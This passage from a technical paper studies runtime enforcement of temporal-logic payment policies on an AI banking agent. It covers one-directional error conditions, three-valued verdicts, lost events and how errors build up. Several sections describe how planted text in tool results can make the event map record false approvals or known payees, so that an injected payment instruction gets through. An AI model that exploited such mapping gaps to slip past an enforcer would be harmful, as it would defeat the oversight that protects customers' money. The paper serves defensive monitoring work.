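The enforcer gets a wrong trace if a model misjudges an email, a parser skips a command, or a text pattern matches a planted line as a bank record. The soundness theorem of Hublet and colleagues covers only the trace that the enforcer reads, so the bank needs a further argument to conclude that its real payments obey P1. That argument works with an imperfect map as long as any errors go in one direction for transfers and in the opposite direction for approvals.

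### Safe and unsafe errors under P1

Compare two traces with the same time-points and timestamps. The real trace contains the transfers that the bank carried out and the approvals that its customers gave. The abstract trace contains the events that the map reported, without the transfers that the enforcer suppressed. Suppose the map meets two conditions:

- It reports every real transfer, though it may also report some that never happened.
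- It reports only real approvals, though it may miss some.

If the abstract trace satisfies P1, so does the real one. The map reports every real transfer, so each real transfer(p, a) also appears in the abstract trace. Because the abstract trace satisfies P1, it contains an approved(p, a) from the 24 hours before that transfer. The map reports only real approvals, so the customer did give this approval. Every real transfer therefore obeyed P1.

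The proof fails if the map breaks either condition, as the first two rows show:

| Error | What really happened | What the map reports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| missed transfer | an unapproved payment to B | nothing | the payment goes through |
| invented approval | an unapproved payment to B | an approval and a transfer | the payment goes through |
| invented transfer | the agent read a statement | a transfer | the enforcer blocks a harmless call |
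| missed approval | an approved payment to B | a transfer | the enforcer blocks a permitted payment |

Conversely, if a map makes only the first two errors, the abstract trace obeys P1 whenever the real one does. Every violation in the abstract trace is therefore real, which might suit an auditor who wants to avoid false accusations. But an agent whose abstract trace shows no violation may still have broken the rule.

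A wrong value counts as two errors. If the map reports a payment of 200 euros as 20, it misses transfer(B, 200) and adds a false transfer(B, 20). An approval for 20 euros then lets 200 euros leave the account.

### The general rule

The same argument works for any MFOTL policy. An event name occurs negatively if it stands under an odd number of negations, and positively if the number is even. In the basic operators, P1 is

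¬(⊤ U ∃p. ∃a. (transfer(p, a) ∧ ¬(⊤ S[0,24h] approved(p, a))))

Here transfer is under one negation, so it occurs negatively, and approved is under two, so it occurs positively. The map must not omit real events whose names occur negatively or invent events whose names occur positively. Any policy that holds on the abstract trace then also holds on the real one.

The proof starts with the smallest parts of the formula and works outwards. For a single event, the claim is the assumption about the map. A negation reverses both the signs beneath it and the direction of the implication, so the claim still holds. For the remaining operators, changing a part from false to true never changes the whole from true to false. Their time intervals give the same result on both traces because the timestamps agree.

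In P3, dispute occurs negatively and freeze occurs positively, so the map must report every real dispute and must not report a freeze that failed. Reporting a dispute that didn't happen only leads to an unnecessary freeze.

The typing rules of Hublet and colleagues track negations in the same way, by swapping the labels C and S at each negation. So in a typing derivation, the events the enforcer suppresses occur negatively, and the events it causes occur positively. The bank can read the safe direction for the events it controls from the derivation.

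Time limits also need a safety margin. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2019), in *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams*, caution that a monitor's conclusions may be valid only for the timestamps it receives, because clocks have limited accuracy. If the clocks that stamp approvals and transfers can each be off by a minute, an approval can be two minutes older than it looks, so the bank should enforce a limit of 23 hours and 58 minutes.

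### Predicates that occur with both signs

Suppose the bank adds a rule that the assistant may send a payee a receipt only after a payment:

□ ∀p,a. receipt(p, a) → ♦ transfer(p, a)

Neither a false transfer event nor a missed one is safe under both policies, because transfer occurs positively in the receipt rule and negatively in P1. Recording a transfer that never happened is safe under P1 but permits a false receipt. Missing a real transfer lets an unapproved payment through under P1, although it is safe under the receipt rule.

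The map can solve this by emitting two versions of the event. It emits possible_transfer(p, a) whenever a payment may have happened, and certain_transfer(p, a) only when the payment server has confirmed one. P1 uses the possible version, and the receipt rule uses the certain one. A payment request that never got an answer produces only the possible version. Researchers in model checking use similar pairs of bounds, called "may" and "must".

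FORGE's cautious dependency graph has only the "may" version, so it can contain extra edges. Some come from a convention Palumbo and colleagues adopted for messages from outside users. FORGE records each such message as depending on the latest message the user could see, even though the earlier message didn't produce the user's text.

Extra edges are safe in a rule that denies an action because of its history, such as the rule against sending secrets under the influence of untrusted text, because they add taint and lead to more denials. But the FDA policy allows an action by following dependency edges from the query back to an approval, so an extra edge could let an agent use an approval that its query didn't depend on. The policy limits this risk by accepting only approvals from the same agent's session. To eliminate the risk, a policy author would need a second relation, "must depend",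 for the rules that allow actions.

### The price in blocked actions

A map that errs only in the safe direction may still be useless. If it reports every call as a transfer and never reports an approval, it meets both conditions for P1, but the enforcer blocks every call. The bank therefore has to measure false blocks separately.

Results on AgentDojo give a rough idea of how much overestimating influence reduces task completion. In attacked runs with the benchmark's repeated prompt, Palumbo and colleagues found that agents completed 72.5% of the users' tasks without FORGE, 63.8% under its provenance policy and 34.4% under the more cautious FIDES policy. The two policies also differ in other ways, so the gap between them isn't due only to overestimating influence. It is still a reason for a bank not to simply choose the most cautious map that meets the conditions.

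### How long an error lasts

Unsafe errors differ greatly in how much they permit:

| Error | What it permits | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| missed transfer(p, a) | this one payment | once |
| false approved(p, a) | any number of payments of a to p under P1 | 24 hours |
| missed revoked(p, a) | more payments under the old approval | until the approval expires |
| false known_payee(p) | payments of any amount to p under P2 | without limit |

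Suppose a false known_payee(X) enters the trace on Monday. The enforcer then lets a payment to X pass P2 on Tuesday, and again a year later. If the bank also enforces P1, each payment still needs an approval, so the false event alone isn't enough to lose money. A false approval event without arguments is worse, because it permits every guarded action. This happened when the keyword map counted Slack invitations as approvals.

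A missed transfer may also have later effects if the bank adds up payments, because the day's total is too low. A mistake in the map itself repeats, so a map with no line for scheduled payments misses all of them.

The bank could limit known payees to 90 days:

□ ∀p,a. transfer(p, a) → ♦[0,90d] known_payee(p)

The time limit stops the damage from one false event after 90 days, unless the map produces the event again. If the agent rereads the same planted text every month, each reading restarts the 90 days. The limit also removes genuine suppliers whom the customer pays once a year.

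When somebody discovers a false entry, the bank needs a way to cancel it. It can record removed(p) and use this policy:

□ ∀p,a. transfer(p, a) → (♦ known_payee(p) ∧ ¬♦ removed(p))

A removal then also overrides later sightings of the same payee. With ¬removed(p) S known_payee(p) instead, the next reading of the planted text would restore the entry. But with the permanent version, the bank needs another event to readmit a payee it removed by mistake.

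### A 1% error rate over a session

Lasting errors accumulate. Suppose each tool result has an independent 1% chance of producing a false enabling event. The chance of at least one such event in n results is 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

| Results | Chance of at least one false enabling event |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 300 | 95.1% |

To keep the chance below 1% over 100 results, the error rate per result would have to be about 0.01%, or one in 10,000.

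If each false event stays valid for only ten results, the chance that one is in force at a given moment is at most 9.6%. Expiry doesn't reduce the chance that one is in force at some point during the 100 results, which is still 63%.

These figures assume that errors are independent, which is doubtful even without an attacker. Results from the same tool share a format, so a pattern that misreads one will probably misread others. If each result has a 1% chance of error, a session with 100 results can have anywhere from a 1% to a 100% chance of containing at least one error, depending on how the errors are related. The chance is 1% if each session's results are either all wrong or all right, and 100% if every session contains exactly one error.

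Even the 1% figure no longer applies under attack, because the attacker looks for text that the map assigns to the wrong event. Kekatos and colleagues tested one example, planted lines. Once the attacker finds such text, they can use it repeatedly.

An attack also connects the false event to the later payment, because the attacker adds the account they want the agent to pay and plants an instruction to pay it. A random error might add an account that the agent would never pay, which does no harm. The chance of a wrong payment could therefore be much lower than 63% in ordinary use and much higher under attack. Binding known payees to the agent's own lookups reduces the risk from planted text, but lowering the map's overall error rate may not.

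### A third truth value

The map can also assign the value "unknown" when the correct value is unclear. For example, if a customer writes "yes, go ahead" after two proposals, the map could give both approvals that value.

Basin and colleagues define a temporal logic that handles data values and time limits, and whose formulas can be true, false or unknown. Earlier three-valued logics for monitoring used "unknown" because the future hadn't happened yet, but assumed that the monitor had a complete record of the past. This logic also allows gaps in that record, for example because a message is late or a component has crashed.

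It combines truth values by Kleene's rules, under which a formula is unknown only if the known parts don't settle it. For a single call, P1 works out as follows:

| Is the call a transfer of a to p? | Did the customer approve it? | P1 | What the enforcer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | true | release the call |
| yes | unknown | unknown | hold it and find out |
| yes | no | false | refuse it |
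| unknown | yes | true | release the call |
| unknown | no | unknown | hold it and find out |

Basin and colleagues prove that filling a gap never reverses a verdict of true or false. Their monitor can therefore report a violation as soon as the available events prove it, without waiting for late messages. If no component fails and every message arrives, it eventually reports every violation. Their prototype handled hundreds to thousands of events per second, depending on the policy.

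Kleene's rules can give the value "unknown" to a statement that is certainly true. Suppose the bank has established that the customer approved either the payment to A or the one to B, but not which. The statement "the customer approved A or B" is then true, but the rules make it unknown because each of its two parts is unknown.

In terms of the bounds above, an event that is possible but not certain has the value unknown, and the three-valued version of P1 is true exactly when the version with bounds holds. So if the enforcer refuses every call with an unknown verdict, it makes the same decisions as before. The third value is useful because it separates calls that break the policy from calls the enforcer lacks the information to judge, and the enforcer can try to get that information.

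The theorem about filling gaps doesn't cover false events. A map that misreads planted text reports known_payee(X) as certain, so the verdict is "true". An unknown value helps only if the map detects that its reading is uncertain.

### Events that get lost

Some events go missing because a message never reaches the enforcer. Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, prove that a monitor sometimes has to answer "unknown" in this situation. Suppose the bank has two payment servers, a combined limit of 1,000 euros and a monitor that must give a verdict every minute. Server 1 reports a payment of 600 euros, and nothing arrives from server 2. There are two possibilities:

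- Server 2 also paid 600 euros, but an attacker blocked its report. The payments exceeded the limit.
- Server 2 paid nothing. The payments stayed within the limit.

The monitor has received exactly the same messages in both cases, so reporting compliance would be wrong in the first and reporting a violation would be wrong in the second. According to their theorem, if an attacker can suppress messages and proving a violation requires events from at least two sources, no monitor can avoid both errors, always give a definite verdict and always meet its deadline. The theorem doesn't apply if all the evidence is in one place, if messages have a maximum delay, or if the monitor has no deadline.

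Unlike a monitor, an enforcer can hold a payment while the verdict is unknown. If every payment passes through one enforcer, the total is also in one place, so spending limits no longer have this problem. Approvals and their withdrawals may still come from elsewhere. If a withdrawal is lost, the old approval stays in force, whereas a lost approval only causes a false block.

Numbering events helps detect such losses. If the service that records withdrawals numbers them and the enforcer receives numbers 5 and 7, then number 6 is missing. A loss at the end of the sequence leaves no gap, so Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues have each source regularly report its highest number so far and the current time. Once the enforcer has everything up to that number, it can conclude that no other withdrawal happened before that time. If the reports stop, a timeout marks the source as unavailable. In their experiments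 with a simulated robot swarm, a coordinator without these checks wrongly reported compliance three times, while the full protocol never did.

The results apply only when sources don't invent or alter events, so they don't cover a poisoned known_payee. Numbering also can't reveal a call that the map received but misclassified as harmless.

Holding an action doesn't work for P3. If a customer's dispute gets lost, the enforcer can't identify which transaction to freeze, and the 24-hour deadline still applies. It has to detect the gap and fetch the missing message before then.

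### Probabilities and people

A monitor can estimate how likely a violation is instead of answering "unknown". *Monitoring with uncertainty* (2013) discusses this for programs that sometimes switch monitoring off to save computing time, so that a trace might read a, b, b, c, gap, b, c. Such estimates need assumptions about what usually happens in the gaps. These assumptions seem reasonable when the gaps result from a schedule, but an attacker may choose what happens in them. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) deals with a different kind of uncertainty. It abstracts the types of events in traces that have no gaps, which is closer to the problem of a tool call that the map can't classify.

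The bank can also ask the customer. This works well for P1, because the missing fact is the customer's own decision. At the bank's approval step, the customer either approves or refuses the payment, and it stays blocked if they don't answer. The customer is a less reliable source for P2, since few people remember whether an account number appeared on an old statement. For a payee with an unknown history, the enforcer should query the bank's records first and ask the customer only if the payee is new.

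A person's answer is itself an enabling event, so the bank has to avoid false answers. A customer who clicks "yes" without reading produces a false approval, which the enforcer then treats as certain. This becomes more likely the more questions the enforcer asks. The bank should therefore ask the customer only when the verdict is unknown. If a call definitely breaks the policy, the bank should refuse it and not offer the customer a button to override the refusal.
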